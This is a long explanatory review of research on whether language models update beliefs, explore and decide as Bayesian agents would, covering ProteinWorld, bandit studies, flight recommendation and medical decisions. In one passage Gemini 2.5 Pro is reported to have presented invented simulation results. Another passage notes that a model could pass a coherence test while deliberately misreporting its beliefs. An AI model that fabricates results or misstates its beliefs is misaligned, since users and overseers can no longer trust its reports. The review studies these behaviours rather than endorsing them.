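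The researchers measured the KL divergence between the exact posterior and the model's. They also compared the final probability the model gave the right answer with that given by a Bayesian agent that chose its own questions or experiments. Without written reasoning, all five models, including Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 3.6 35B, diverged substantially from the exact posterior after a few results. Their final probability for the right answer was at least 30 percentage points lower than the Bayesian agent's in both environments.

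In an example with four proteins, one measurement was 29 times as probable for a protein called Xylocorein as for the only serious alternative. With equal priors, the exact posterior for Xylocorein is 0.967. Gemma 4 31B gave it 0.643, so it identified the right protein but treated strong evidence as weak. With reasoning on, Gemma wrote out the formula for each density, calculated the four values, applied Bayes' rule and arrived at 0.967.

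Reasoning improved all three models that supported it. In the simple version of ProteinWorld they came close to the exact posterior, and Gemma 4 31B matched the Bayesian agent throughout. Its updates in twenty questions were mostly consistent for up to ten answers. The remaining errors in ProteinWorld were arithmetic mistakes or answers cut off at the token limit. Models often used thousands of extra tokens to recheck a correct result.

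Part of the improvement in twenty questions may come from a change in how the team measured beliefs. The team used token probabilities for models without reasoning and stated probabilities for models with it. This doesn't affect ProteinWorld, where the team used stated probabilities in both cases.

In the hard version, reasoning alone was not enough for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The model recognised that the problem needed a simulation, but it had no means of running one and reported invented results. When the researchers told it not to simulate, it replaced distributions with their averages and ruled out two proteins that were still plausible. With access to Python, it wrote and ran a correct simulation. These are its probabilities in an example with four proteins and two experimental results:

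| Protein | Reasoning only | Told not to simulate | Reasoning and code | Reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronocortin | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.37 | 0.36 |
| Glycorectin | 0.01 | 0.45 | 0.21 | 0.22 |
| Luminase | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.15 | 0.16 |
| Somatoplexin | 0.85 | 0.00 | 0.27 | 0.26 |

The zero probabilities are the most serious errors, because under Bayes' rule no later evidence can raise them. Gemini with code matched the Bayesian agent over the full set of hard problems.

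These results matter for designing AI systems that do research. Earlier systems such as BED-LLM, by Choudhury and colleagues, asked a model only for the probabilities of single answers and combined those probabilities outside the model. When Filbry's team had three reasoning models play all of twenty questions themselves, the models did about as well as BED-LLM, and sometimes better.

### Bayes' rule in one pass and on paper

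A language model produces each token with a forward pass, which is one run of its network on the text so far. The claim that pretraining makes models Bayesian is about the probabilities this pass produces. A model that writes out Bayes' rule, or writes a program that applies it, uses many forward passes to carry out a known procedure. Similarly, a student who can apply the rule on paper may still judge evidence badly when there is no time to calculate. Success with reasoning or code therefore shows that a model can apply Bayes' rule when a problem calls for it, but is weak evidence about whether its next-token predictions follow the rule.

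The failures without reasoning are also only indirect evidence. In ProteinWorld, the prompt states the prior and the likelihoods, so the model doesn't have to infer a latent task from examples. After six results, it has to evaluate and combine up to 48 probability densities without writing out intermediate steps. A network could fail at this arithmetic and still be close to Bayesian on the kinds of text it saw in training. Even an ideal predictor of text might state the wrong posterior. If people who write down probabilities tend to underreact to evidence, the best prediction of the next number will also be too close to the prior.

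The direct tests of the claim read token probabilities before the model does any reasoning, on data for which the right update is known. In the coin experiments by Gupta's and Samanta's teams, forecasts mostly moved in the right direction, but by amounts that varied between models. Kim and colleagues also read token probabilities when they applied the martingale test to ordinary questions. All the models in these studies are open and have at most 70 billion weights. Repeating the tests on the strongest commercial models would require access to their token probabilities and a way to switch off their reasoning.

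When a model reasons before answering, the belief that matters to the user is the one it reaches after reasoning, and this can differ between runs. Smolin and Wilder had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 reason about the same case several times, then asked for a probability several times after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the answers came from differences between the pieces of reasoning. Filbry's team recommends that AI systems for research keep an explicit record of their current probabilities, so that beliefs stay consistent between conversations and people can inspect them.

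## Whether models explore as a Bayesian decision-maker would

A model can update correctly on all the evidence it receives and still fail to look for the evidence it lacks. In the earlier game with two arms, the greedy player has the right beliefs about arm B but always pulls arm A, so it never finds out whether B is better. Tests of prediction can't reveal this fault because the experimenters choose what the model sees, whereas in a bandit problem that depends on the model's own choices. A Bayesian would explore by planning ahead or, with less computation, by posterior sampling.

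### Bandits described in a prompt

*Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?* (Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 on bandit problems described in words. In the harder problem, one of five arms gave a point with probability 0.6, and the other four each gave one with probability 0.4. In each of 100 rounds, the prompt included the results so far and the model chose an arm.

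The researchers varied the prompt in five ways. They presented the arms as buttons or as advertisements, hinted at the need to explore or stayed neutral, and gave either every past result or only each arm's average. They also asked for either one arm or a probability for every arm, with or without written reasoning. Combining these choices gives 32 prompt designs. Because GPT-4 was expensive to run, they tested it on only ten representative set-ups.

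The model explored well in only one set-up, which used GPT-4 at temperature 0 with the hint, the averages and written reasoning. The others failed in one of two ways. In most, the model often stopped choosing the best arm altogether. With the plainest prompt, GPT-4 did this in more than 60% of 20 games of 500 rounds each. Longer games can't correct the mistake, because the model no longer collects information about the arm it abandoned. In a few set-ups that asked for probabilities, the model instead kept choosing all the arms about equally often, so it gathered information but made little use of it.

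Rewards over 100 rounds did not reveal the first kind of failure. On a scale where 0 means always choosing a worse arm and 1 means always choosing the best, GPT-4's median game with the plainest prompt scored 0.63, while Thompson sampling's scored 0.47. Yet in half of its ten games, GPT-4 never chose the best arm after round 50. A player who settles on one arm early does very well if that arm is the best, but otherwise falls further behind with each round. Krishnamurthy's team therefore relied on failure rates instead of rewards.

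They also conclude that the averages were essential to the one success, but chance could easily have produced the difference they found. In 40 games of 200 rounds, GPT-4 abandoned the best arm in about one game (3%) when it was given averages and about five (12%) when it was given the full list of results. The successful set-up resembled Thompson sampling in how often it chose each arm, but it can't have been sampling from a posterior, because at temperature 0 GPT-4 gives the same answer whenever it is given the same history. A posterior sampler's choice would vary as long as more than one arm might be the best.

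### Newer tests

Small models still abandon good arms. Gurjar, Ishmam and Marino (2026), in *DORA Explorer*, gave Llama 3.1 8B a similar bandit with 500 rounds:

| Method | Total regret | Games in which the best arm was absent from the second half |
|---|---|---|
| UCB | 17.6 | 1% |
| Thompson sampling | 25.7 | 0% |
| Greedy | 48.5 | 47% |
| Llama, temperature 0 | 90.0 | 90% |
| Llama, temperature 1 | 86.9 | 85% |
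| Llama, temperature 1.5 | 34.6 | 0% |
| Llama with DORA | 28.7 | 0% |

The figures for temperature 0 match what we would see if Llama settled on one arm at the start of every game and happened to pick the best one in 2 games out of 20. Raising the temperature to 1.5 removed most of the regret just by making the choices more random, though it also produced more invalid answers. DORA has the model propose several actions and then samples one, at first almost at random and later almost always the one with the highest score. Its regret is close to Thompson sampling's, but the researchers set the schedule that makes it explore, so the result doesn't show that Llama can judge when information is worth having.

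Reasoning models explore more, though not reliably. *Comparing Exploration-Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans* (2025) distinguishes directed exploration (choosing an arm because little is known about it) from random variation in choices. Reasoning raised directed exploration to human levels when the arms' payoffs stayed fixed, but not when they changed over time. In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026), GPT-5 and two other models chose between two peers over 50 rounds. GPT-5 explored the most but still often settled on one peer too soon. That study compares the models with UCB, so it doesn't measure how far GPT-5 is from posterior sampling.

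### When the options have names

A classical bandit algorithm uses only its past choices and their rewards, while a language model also reads the arms' names. *Semantic Bandits* (Austin, Suleman and Cheung, 2026) tested how much the names matter with three arms, which gave fixed rewards of 75, 50 and 25 points in the simplest version. The names were random strings, ranks such as "Highest" and "Lowest", words of praise or disgust, or descriptions that hinted at the reward. In some runs the names fitted the rewards, and in others the researchers swapped the names of the best and worst arms.

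The table shows regret when the arms were items of clothing to recommend. A regret of 0 means always choosing the best arm, and 1 means always choosing the worst. UCB, which doesn't use the items' names, had a regret of 0.15.

| Model | Random names | Correct ranks | Swapped ranks | Swapped descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B | 0.16 | 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 0.47 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.91 |
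| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.22 | 0.56 |

Each figure comes from only ten runs, so small differences mean little. But OLMo went from almost always choosing the best arm to almost always choosing the worst when only the names changed.

A Bayesian would use the names too, since they are evidence about the rewards, and would reasonably start with the arm called "Highest". The mistake is never trying the other arms. Suppose a game has 99 rounds left, and the arm called "Lowest" gives either 50 points less than "Highest", as the names suggest, or 50 points more. If the names are right, trying "Lowest" once loses 50 points. If they are wrong, switching to "Lowest" gains 50 points in each of the 99 rounds. Trying it is therefore worthwhile if the chance that the names are wrong is above 1%. A prior could justify OLMo's behaviour only if it made the names almost certain to be right.

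The models generally explored more when the researchers made the rewards negative (−25, −50 and −75), although the differences between the arms stayed the same. This is easier to reconcile with Bayesian inference, because a player who expects rewards to be positive will take −25 as a sign that the other arms are probably better.

Warning the models that names might mislead them usually increased exploration slightly, and also telling them to explore increased it a lot. These instructions mostly reduced regret when the names were wrong and raised it when the names were right, but the size of the effect varied greatly between models and settings.

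### Gathering evidence and drawing conclusions

A poor bandit score can result from gathering the wrong evidence or from drawing the wrong conclusion. Guiomar, Torre and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models*, separate these two causes with a game of four buttons. One button shows red 90% of the time and the others 50%. The player tests buttons for 2 to 15 rounds, then says which one is different, and only that final answer counts. In each round, up to three of the buttons may be unavailable.

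The best strategy is always to test the available button that is most likely to be the odd one out, so good exploration in this game often means retesting the leading candidate instead of trying a new button. For example, one red result from button A raises the probability that A is the odd one out from 25% to 37.5%. If one test remains, testing A again gives the player a 44% chance of a correct final answer. Testing any other button leaves the chance at 37.5%, because neither result would give the player a better answer than A.

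An ideal player wins 67.8% of games. The 46 people who completed the experiment won about 61%, and the best language models did about as well. To find out why players fell short, Guiomar's team calculated how often each player would have won by drawing the Bayesian conclusion from the evidence they had gathered. People lost 1.5 percentage points through their choice of tests and 5.8 through their final answers. Models with extended reasoning lost more through their tests (5.1 points) than through their answers (2.9 points).

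For the eight models that the researchers ran with both less and more reasoning, the extra reasoning reduced the loss from final answers by 10.9 points but the loss from testing by only 3.0. Every language model chose its tests worse than people did. Some of the models' losses came from trying to test unavailable buttons, but reasoning still helped final answers more than testing when the researchers excluded those games. Too little reasoning about tests doesn't explain the difference either, since the open model gpt-oss 20b used roughly 8,000 to 12,000 tokens to choose tests and only 2,000 to 5,000 for its final answer.

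GPT-5 shows the same imbalance. Without extended reasoning, it chose buttons almost regardless of the results so far. With extended reasoning, the buttons it tested by the end of 15-round games had an average posterior probability of 61%, compared with 80% for its final answers. It could evidently work out which button was most likely but didn't always use this when deciding what to test.

A model's stated intention to explore can also be a poor guide to what it does. In *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026), reasoning models mentioned exploration in 92% of their written reasoning, but a stronger stated intention to explore wasn't associated with rarer or more novel choices. This doesn't necessarily mean the models explored badly, because the button game shows that the most novel choice isn't always the most informative. Some reasoning models do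 choose informative tests, as Gemma 4 31B did in the simpler version of ProteinWorld.

Developers can also leave exploration to a separate algorithm. In *When Do We Need LLMs?*, Berdica, Acero and colleagues (2026) asked language models several times to estimate each option's reward, then used a version of UCB to choose an option based on the average and spread of the answers. This worked best when rewards depended on the meaning of a text. Overall, though, conventional bandit algorithms given a numerical summary of the text were at least as accurate and cost much less to run.

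### Testing transformers trained to make decisions

The language models above had no special training for these games. The Decision-Pretrained Transformer is trained for them, and in theory it would be a posterior sampler if it fitted its training data exactly. In *Is In-Context Reinforcement Learning A Posterior Sampler?*, Chen and colleagues test whether trained networks are posterior samplers in practice.

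Small four-layer transformers were trained on three kinds of bandit. In the Gaussian bandits, each of five arms had an unknown average reward with normally distributed noise. In the Bernoulli bandits, each of five arms gave one point or nothing. In the linear bandits, the average rewards of ten arms depended on two unknown numbers that all the arms shared.

The tests use two conditions that hold for posterior samplers with any prior. One is that a posterior sampler's choices depend only on the information that affects its posterior. If a Gaussian arm has paid a total of S over N pulls, and its noise has a known variance σ², the likelihood of an average reward μ is

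P(rewards | μ) ∝ exp((μS − μ²N/2)/σ²)

Two records of pulls and rewards must lead a Bayesian decision-maker to the same choice probabilities if they have the same number of pulls and the same total reward for every arm, even if the individual rewards or their order differ. Chen's team call this sufficient-statistic invariance.

They altered each record in two ways that keep these numbers the same. Sorting puts the pulls in ascending order of reward. Reward replacement gives each arm new rewards with the same average, so an arm that paid 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 might now show 0.1, 0.3 and 1.1. Bernoulli rewards can only be 0 or 1, so they used only sorting for those bandits. For each test, they compared the average choice probabilities before and after the change across 5,000 new bandits, using records of 25 to 500 pulls. The networks failed every test. The largest p-value, which is the probability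 of a difference at least this big if the condition held, was about 0.0002.

The other condition is the martingale property, applied to choices. If a network generates more pulls and rewards and adds them to its record, its probability of choosing each arm should stay the same on average. The standard network predicts only actions, so Chen's team built two variants that also predict rewards. DPT′ learns to predict the best action and its reward, while GDPT learns to predict the next pull and reward in records of Thompson sampling. Each test used 5,000 generated continuations of a single record. DPT′ failed every test, and GDPT failed 78 of 80. In the Gaussian bandits, GDPT's regret still stayed close to that of Thompson sampling.

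Sensitivity to order was not the main cause. When the researchers rebuilt the standard network and DPT′ so that the order of the record couldn't affect them, and tested them on Gaussian bandits, both networks still failed the replacement tests and DPT′ still failed the martingale tests.

### How much the failures show

With 5,000 records, a test can detect a very small difference. Suppose that altering a record changes an arm's probability by an amount that varies across records with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. An average change of a quarter of a point would be enough to fail the test. The p-values in the invariance tests imply that the average change was between about 0.08 and more than 0.5 standard deviations. The changes were therefore systematic, but the p-values don't give the standard deviation, so a change of half a standard deviation could be half a percentage point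 or ten percentage points.

Total variation distance measures the difference between two sets of probabilities as half the sum of their absolute differences. If Thompson sampling chooses three arms with probabilities 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10, and a network chooses them with probabilities 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10, the distance is 0.10. When rewards lie between 0 and 1, the expected reward in that round can differ by at most 0.10, and it differs by much less if the first two arms are almost equally good.

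Chen's team plot this distance between their networks and Thompson sampling. On fixed records from Gaussian bandits, it stayed above zero for both DPT′ and GDPT, even though their choices earned nearly as much reward as Thompson sampling's. But any imperfectly trained network will have a distance above zero, so what matters is how large it is and whether it shrinks with more training or a bigger network.

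The altered records were also very unlike the training data. In a sorted record of several hundred pulls, all the lowest rewards come first, which would almost never happen by chance. The noise in the replaced Gaussian rewards had a variance of about 0.33, compared with 0.09 in training. Training does little to correct errors in such rare contexts, as the log-loss derivation showed. The changes had to be drastic because the test compares averages, which stay the same under any change that preserves the overall distribution of records. The failures show that the networks haven't learned posterior sampling as a general rule, but they are weaker evidence of how the networks handle ordinary records.

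The martingale failures of DPT′ are weak evidence against posterior sampling, because even a perfectly trained version would fail. DPT′ learns the reward of the best arm, so the rewards it generates are too high on average. In the game with two arms, B is the better arm with probability 0.45. B's chance of giving a reward averages 0.775 when it is the better arm, but 0.5 overall. A perfect DPT′ would generate pulls of B that are rewarded 77.5% of the time, and after reading one generated pull and its result, it would choose B with an average probability of 0.51 instead of 0.45. GDPT learns ordinary rewards and doesn't have this problem, so its failures are better evidence.

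Failing the martingale test is not evidence of bad decisions. In the same game with two pulls, the Bayes-optimal planner always starts with B and switches to A if B fails, so its probability of choosing B falls from 1 on the first pull to an average of 0.5 on the second. The planner therefore fails the test, although no player with the same information can expect to earn more.

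## Whether models act on the beliefs they hold

A Bayesian agent updates its beliefs on evidence, uses them to calculate each option's expected utility, and chooses the option with the highest. Regret and accuracy measure only the final choice, so they can't show whether a model chose well because of what it believed. Many different beliefs can lead to the same choice, and a model with the right belief can still fail to act on it.

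For example, suppose two assistants choose flights for a user whose price preference is a weight from −1 (strongly prefers cheap flights) through 0 (indifferent) to 1 (strongly prefers expensive flights). One assistant is certain that the weight is −0.5. The other thinks −1 and 0 are equally probable. A flight's utility is the sum of its features multiplied by the user's weights, so its expected utility depends only on the average of each weight under the assistant's beliefs. Both assistants have an average price weight of −0.5, so if they agree about the other weights, they recommend the same flight every time. They differ only in how they learn, because if the user's next choice rules out −1, the second assistant moves to 0 while the first stays at −0.5.

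### Recommending flights to a stranger

Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested language models on the flight task that Tsvilodub's team later used. The model has five rounds to infer a simulated user's weights on departure time, duration, number of stops and price. The features are scaled to between 0 and 1, and each weight is −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1. There are 5⁴ − 1 = 624 possible users, excluding the one who is indifferent to everything. After each round, the researchers tested the model on 100 new sets of three flights.

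The ideal Bayesian assistant starts with equal probability on all 624 users. After each pick, it rules out the users who would have picked differently, then recommends the flight with the highest utility under the remaining users' average weights.

A smaller version, with two features and weights of −1, 0 or 1, shows why even this assistant makes mistakes. Suppose a user picks a flight with price 0.2 and duration 0.6 over one with price 0.8 and duration 0.3. Four of the eight possible users would make that choice. Three of them want cheap flights but differ about duration, and the fourth cares only about having a long flight. Their average weights are −0.75 for price and 0.25 for duration. If the next choice is between flight A (price 0.5, duration 0.1) and flight B (price 0.4, duration 0.9), A has an expected utility of −0.35 and B has −0.075, so the assistant recommends B. Three of the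 four users would prefer B, but the one who wants flights both cheap and short would prefer A.

In the full task, the assistant's recommendations matched the user's choice 58% of the time after one round and 81% after five. Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B scored 37 or 38% after five rounds, hardly better than the 33% expected from guessing. The best of the eight language models, Llama 3 70B, reached 58%, and people who played the assistant for some of the users reached 47%. Gemma did no better when asked to think step by step or when given 30 rounds.

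Qiu's team tested whether the models' errors came from poor beliefs about the user or from failing to act on those beliefs. They asked the models to rate the user's tastes on a five-point scale, which for price ran from strongly favouring cheap flights to strongly favouring expensive ones. An ordinary program then worked out the best flight from the ratings. This raised Gemma's accuracy from 37% to 48%, so the model had learned something about the user that it didn't use. Its beliefs were also poor, since 48% is still far below 81%.

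Another test isolated the step from belief to choice. The researchers wrote the ideal assistant's beliefs about the user into the prompt, but Gemma recommended the right flight only 38% of the time. The program chose the right flight 62% of the time using the beliefs that Gemma then stated. The researchers acknowledge that another way of presenting the beliefs might have worked better.

Google Research's *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians* attributes such failures to simple heuristics, like assuming that everyone wants the cheapest flight. This explanation fits Gemini 1.5 Pro, which predicted, when asked before the first round, that users would prefer cheap and short flights. It fits Gemma less well, since Gemma mostly predicted that users would have no preference.

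### Learning from a teacher that makes mistakes

Qiu's team then fine-tuned the three smaller models on 6,240 conversations, ten for each user, in two ways. In one version, the assistant always recommended the flight the user went on to pick. In the other, it gave the Bayesian assistant's recommendations, including the wrong ones. The table shows Gemma's percentage accuracy after five rounds. The models had no training on hotels or shopping.

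| Task | Original Gemma | Trained on true answers | Trained on Bayesian assistant | Reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flights | 37 | 61 | 76 | 81 (Bayesian assistant) |
| Hotels | 37 | 53 | 66 | 81 (Bayesian assistant) |
| Web shopping | 54 | 61 | 73 | 84 (trained on shopping) |

Although some of the Bayesian assistant's answers are wrong, they teach the model more than the true answers do. In the two-feature example, the true answer is A for one of the four remaining users and B for the other three. The model can't tell these users apart, so when the true answer is A, it learns to expect something its evidence doesn't support. The Bayesian assistant answers B for all four. By the log-loss derivation, a model with unlimited data would learn the frequencies of 1/4 and 3/4 from the true answers and also favour B. With 6,240 conversations, it rarely sees the same evidence twice, so training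 on answers that already average over the possible users should help.

This explanation is plausible, but the experiments don't establish it. Qiu's team report that training on more conversations brought no significant improvement, which counts against it somewhat, although they give no figures. They did rule out two other explanations. Mistakes alone don't help. A Gemma model trained on true answers, with 40% replaced by random wrong ones, reached only 45%. The teacher doesn't need a correct prior either. Gemma reached 71% with a teacher that started from Gemma's own stated prior and 66% with one that started from the opposite prior, both above the 61% it reached with true answers.

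The transfer to hotels is modest evidence of a general skill, because that task has the same structure with different features. The transfer to web shopping is stronger evidence, because that task uses real products described in text. But nobody has calculated the Bayesian answer for the shopping task, so the result shows that the model adapts better to a user without showing that it does so by Bayesian updating. The advantage of Bayesian training over training on true answers also varies by model. For Qwen, Bayesian training led to 69% on shopping, compared with 66% for training on true answers.

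When the users were 500 people, the Bayes-trained models did better than both the answer-trained models and the Bayesian assistant. People picked the flight implied by their stated preferences only about 60% of the time, but the assistant assumes that they always do, so a single inconsistent pick makes it permanently rule out the user's true weights. The assistant did worse because its likelihood was wrong for people, so the result isn't evidence against Bayesian updating.

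### Reading the trained model's beliefs

Tsvilodub and colleagues tested the three versions of Gemma 2 9B (original, answer-trained and Bayes-trained) against four requirements, each more demanding than the one before. The model must act as the Bayesian assistant would, encode the right beliefs, rely on them, and use them to choose by expected utility.

The Bayes-trained model matched the assistant's recommendation 84% of the time and the answer-trained model 69%, while the original model was near chance. These figures measure agreement with the assistant, not with the user, so a well-founded guess counts as a success even when it is wrong. Shuffling the earlier rounds made no significant difference to either trained model, as expected if they treat the rounds as exchangeable.

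The two models also made different mistakes. When the Bayes-trained model disagreed with the assistant, it gave an average probability of 52% to the assistant's second choice and 17% to its last, compared with 48% and 26% for the answer-trained model. The Bayes-trained model was also more likely to be uncertain when the assistant's options were nearly equal in value.

The researchers looked for beliefs inside the models by fitting linear maps from the activations to the assistant's probabilities, as Shai's team had done with small transformers. For the fifth round, they looked for the prior, which is the belief about each feature after four rounds, and the posterior. They also looked for the change in belief from one round to the next, as a rough stand-in for the likelihood.

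The prior, the posterior and the update all became readable in layers 15 to 25 of 42 in the two trained models, but not in the original model. For the prior, the KL divergence from the assistant's belief fell to 0.25 in the Bayes-trained model and 0.40 in the answer-trained one, compared with 0.62 to 0.77 for a uniform guess, depending on the feature. For the posterior, it fell to 0.35 and 0.45. The correlation with the assistant's update was 0.59 and 0.53.

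The two trained models are fairly close on these measures, and a belief that researchers can read from a model may not affect its recommendation. How accurately the researchers could read a model's prior in a conversation didn't predict how closely the model's choice probabilities matched the assistant's.

### Changing the beliefs

Tsvilodub's team therefore replaced the model's beliefs and checked whether its recommendations changed accordingly. For example, to make the model believe that a user strongly prefers short flights, they averaged its activations over the 500 training cases in which it held that belief most strongly. They then mixed this average in equal parts with the activations for a new user. For each new case, they calculated whether the replacement belief should change the model's recommendation.

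Each model's score is the average of its accuracy on cases where the recommendation should change and its accuracy on cases where it should stay the same. A model that never changes its recommendation scores 0.5. The Bayes-trained model scored 0.77, and the answer-trained model scored 0.52 according to the main text, or 0.54 if we average the detailed results. Adding a random vector of the same size hardly affected the recommendations, so the disturbance alone doesn't explain the Bayes-trained model's response.

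This is evidence that the Bayes-trained model uses its beliefs, but weaker evidence than the score suggests. The researchers had to alter the activations at 33 tokens and eight layers at once. Altering a single position in a single layer had no effect on the recommendations, so they haven't found one place where the model keeps its belief. An edit this large may also change more than the belief, and the comparison with a random vector can't rule that out. They chose the tokens and layers to suit the Bayes-trained model, so the answer-trained model might respond better to a different edit. When they repeated the experiment, the effect was smaller in Llama 3.1 8B and near chance in Qwen 2.5 7B.

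In upper layers, the belief could still be read, but changing it no longer affected the recommendation. When the edit failed in the Bayes-trained model, the recommendation usually stayed the same rather than changing to the wrong flight. Larger changes in belief were more likely to take effect.

The researchers also tested how the Bayes-trained model combines evidence. A Bayesian can update the posterior after every round or compute it once at the end from all the evidence. The researchers blocked connections between parts of the conversation so that the model could use only one of these methods. Agreement with the assistant fell from 84% to 68% when the model could combine the evidence only at the end, and to 56% when it had to update round by round. Combining the evidence at the end therefore describes the model better, but not fully, since blocking the other connections still reduced agreement.

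The last requirement is that a model use its beliefs when it makes a choice. If the Bayes-trained model's only advantage were better beliefs, giving those beliefs to the answer-trained model should close the gap between them. The transfer raised the answer-trained model's score from 0.52 to 0.61, well short of the Bayes-trained model's 0.77. The reverse transfer lowered the Bayes-trained model's score to 0.61. The Bayes-trained model therefore seems both to have better beliefs and to use them better. However, the gain would also be partial if the two models encoded the same belief differently.

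The researchers also fed each model's decoded beliefs into the assistant's expected-utility formula. This raised agreement with the assistant by only 2 percentage points, to 86%, for the Bayes-trained Gemma, and by 9 points, to 78%, for the answer-trained one. These results suggest that the Bayes-trained model makes nearly full use of its beliefs and that most of its remaining errors come from errors in those beliefs. The answer-trained model has information about the user that it doesn't use in its recommendations.

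Llama showed the same pattern, with gains of 3 and 10 points, but in Qwen the gains were 7 and 6. So the claim in the paper's title that Bayesian training makes models "as Bayesian as their beliefs allow" holds for two of the three models. Even for those two, the calculation shows only that a formula outside the model does about as well as the model. Tsvilodub's team say they don't know how the model computes expected utility, if it does.

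### Testing beliefs without knowing the utilities

In the flight task, the researchers know how a good assistant should value each option. Medical decisions are harder to judge because a model that puts the chance of disease at 30% and diagnoses it anyway may weigh a missed case much more heavily than a false alarm. Almost any single choice is reasonable under some utility function, so *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* examines whether any utility function could reconcile a model's stated probabilities with its whole pattern of choices.

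The test allows for some randomness in the choices, but the utilities may depend only on the action and the true condition, because utilities that also varied by patient could fit any set of choices. A suitable utility function exists exactly when the choices meet two criteria.

One condition is that a model's choices reveal nothing about the patient beyond its stated probability. Suppose a model gives each of 100 patients a 30% chance of disease, and 30 of them have it. The model diagnoses the disease in 40 patients, of whom 20 are ill, and rules it out in the other 60, of whom 10 are ill. The stated probability is accurate on average, but the disease rate is 50% among the patients it diagnosed and 17% among the rest. No utility function can explain this difference, because the model gave every patient the same probability.

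The other condition is that choices shift steadily in one direction as the stated probability p rises. If qₐ(p) is the probability of choosing action a, and dₐ is how much more that action is worth when the patient is ill than when the patient is healthy, then for every p below p′

Σ qₐ(p) × dₐ ≤ Σ qₐ(p′) × dₐ, summed over actions

This condition is easy to satisfy because the researchers may pick whichever values of dₐ fit best. A model that became less likely to diagnose a disease as its stated probability of that disease rose could still pass if it were assigned a perverse utility function.

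The study tested GPT-5 (with minimal and with high reasoning), DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout on 200 cases from each of four sources. Two sources were real datasets on heart disease and diabetes. The other two were probability models of children with fever and crying children, built by a paediatric expert. Each language model could diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer, and it stated its probabilities in a separate conversation.

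All 16 combinations of model and dataset failed the first condition. To measure the size of the failure, the researchers predicted the patients' true conditions from the stated probability alone, and then from the probability and the choice together. Adding the choice reduced the squared error by an average of about 5% for GPT-5 with high reasoning and for DeepSeek R1, 6% for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning and 15% for Llama. The choices clearly shifted in one direction in nine combinations. Six others were compatible with such a shift but inconclusive, and only Llama on the fever cases clearly violated this condition.

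All the models failed the test, but this is less serious than it sounds. A model that rounds its probabilities to the nearest 10%, or states a slightly different number each time, would also fail, because its choices could reflect finer differences than its reports do. GPT-5 with minimal reasoning failed on the diabetes data even though its choices did not improve the prediction there. Passing would not prove much either, because, as the researchers note, a sufficiently sophisticated model could pass while deliberately misreporting its beliefs.

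### Models without special training

A stricter test is possible when the prompt states the costs. Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, use decisions with two options, to act or to hold. If the event has probability p, acting has an expected cost of (1 − p) × c(false alarm), and holding has an expected cost of p × c(miss). Acting is therefore better when p is above

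c(false alarm) / (c(false alarm) + c(miss))

In one case, a college decides whether to give a student extra support. Unnecessary support costs 100 and failing to prevent a dropout costs 1,000, so the college should offer support if the chance of dropping out is above 100/1,100, or about 9%. A model that estimates the chance at 20% should offer it. If the two costs were equal, a model with the same estimate should not.

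The researchers tested six small models from 2026, with 2 to 12 billion weights, on 200 cases from 20 datasets. When the models answered directly, between a quarter and a half of their decisions contradicted the probability they had stated in the same answer. Their probability estimates also shifted by about 16 to 24 percentage points, after an allowance for random variation, when the prompt introduced the costs. This shift is also an error, because the price of support is not evidence about whether a student will drop out.

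Step-by-step reasoning cut the contradictions to 5–8% in three of the larger models. Fine-tuning these models on worked decisions cut the rate below 2% when the costs were described in ways the models had seen in training. With unfamiliar descriptions, fine-tuning worked less well, and sometimes worse than reasoning without it. The training targets used each model's own earlier probabilities, so this method makes decisions follow beliefs without making the beliefs more accurate.

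Small models also often failed to identify when a problem lacked the costs needed to make a decision. Yamin's team tested this by replacing one or both costs with irrelevant details. Before fine-tuning, models answering directly correctly identified which costs were missing, if any, in 11 to 43% of cases. After fine-tuning, five of the six did so in at least 93% of cases.

These failures are much rarer in the strongest models. Smolin and Wilder described the same decision in three ways: as an instruction to act above a 20% probability, as a bet that wins four points or loses one, and as a choice in which a miss is penalized four times as heavily as a false alarm. The right threshold is 20% in each case. Weaker models, such as Gemma 3 4B, used different thresholds for different descriptions and often needed a higher probability before betting. Risk aversion could justify some of this caution.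 GPT-5.6 Terra came closest to the stated thresholds and treated the three descriptions almost alike.

Smolin and Wilder also estimated a single belief for each case from some of a model's answers and used it to predict the others. For the strongest models, the predictions remained accurate for subjects and descriptions they hadn't used to fit their method. For example, a method fitted to decisions about kidney disease could predict decisions in a party game about hidden roles. For weak models, they had to fit the method separately to each setting.

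Special training is therefore not always necessary for choices to follow beliefs. Small models often fail at the step from belief to choice, while the best models mostly choose as their stated beliefs and the stated costs require. But a single number can predict a model's answers without being what produces them. Tsvilodub's team transferred the Bayes-trained model's beliefs for two of the four features into the original Gemma, and the score stayed at chance (0.52). The original Gemma could hardly do the task, so this result is weak evidence about stronger models. Repeating the test on GPT-5.6 Terra would require access to its internal states.

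## How many examples in-context learning needs

The number of examples a Bayesian predictor needs depends on the prior probability of the true task and on how strongly each example favours that task over other possible tasks. Researchers have compared formulas based on these two factors with the learning curves of small transformers and of language models.

### What an improbable task costs

A Bayesian predictor's total log loss exceeds that of a predictor that knows the true task by at most log(1/P(θ*)), where P(θ*) is the prior probability of the true task. For a task with a prior of 1/1,000, this bound is about 10 bits.

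Suppose that each example is twice as probable under this task as under its rivals, and so doubles the task's odds. The odds start at 1 to 999. After 10 examples they are 1,024 to 999, or about even, and after 17 they are about 131 to 1, a probability of 99%. A task with a prior of one in a million needs only 10 more examples to reach each point, because the number of examples needed grows with the logarithm of 1/P(θ*). The strength of the evidence matters more than the prior. If each example quadrupled the odds, the first task would need 5 examples for even odds and 9 for 99%.

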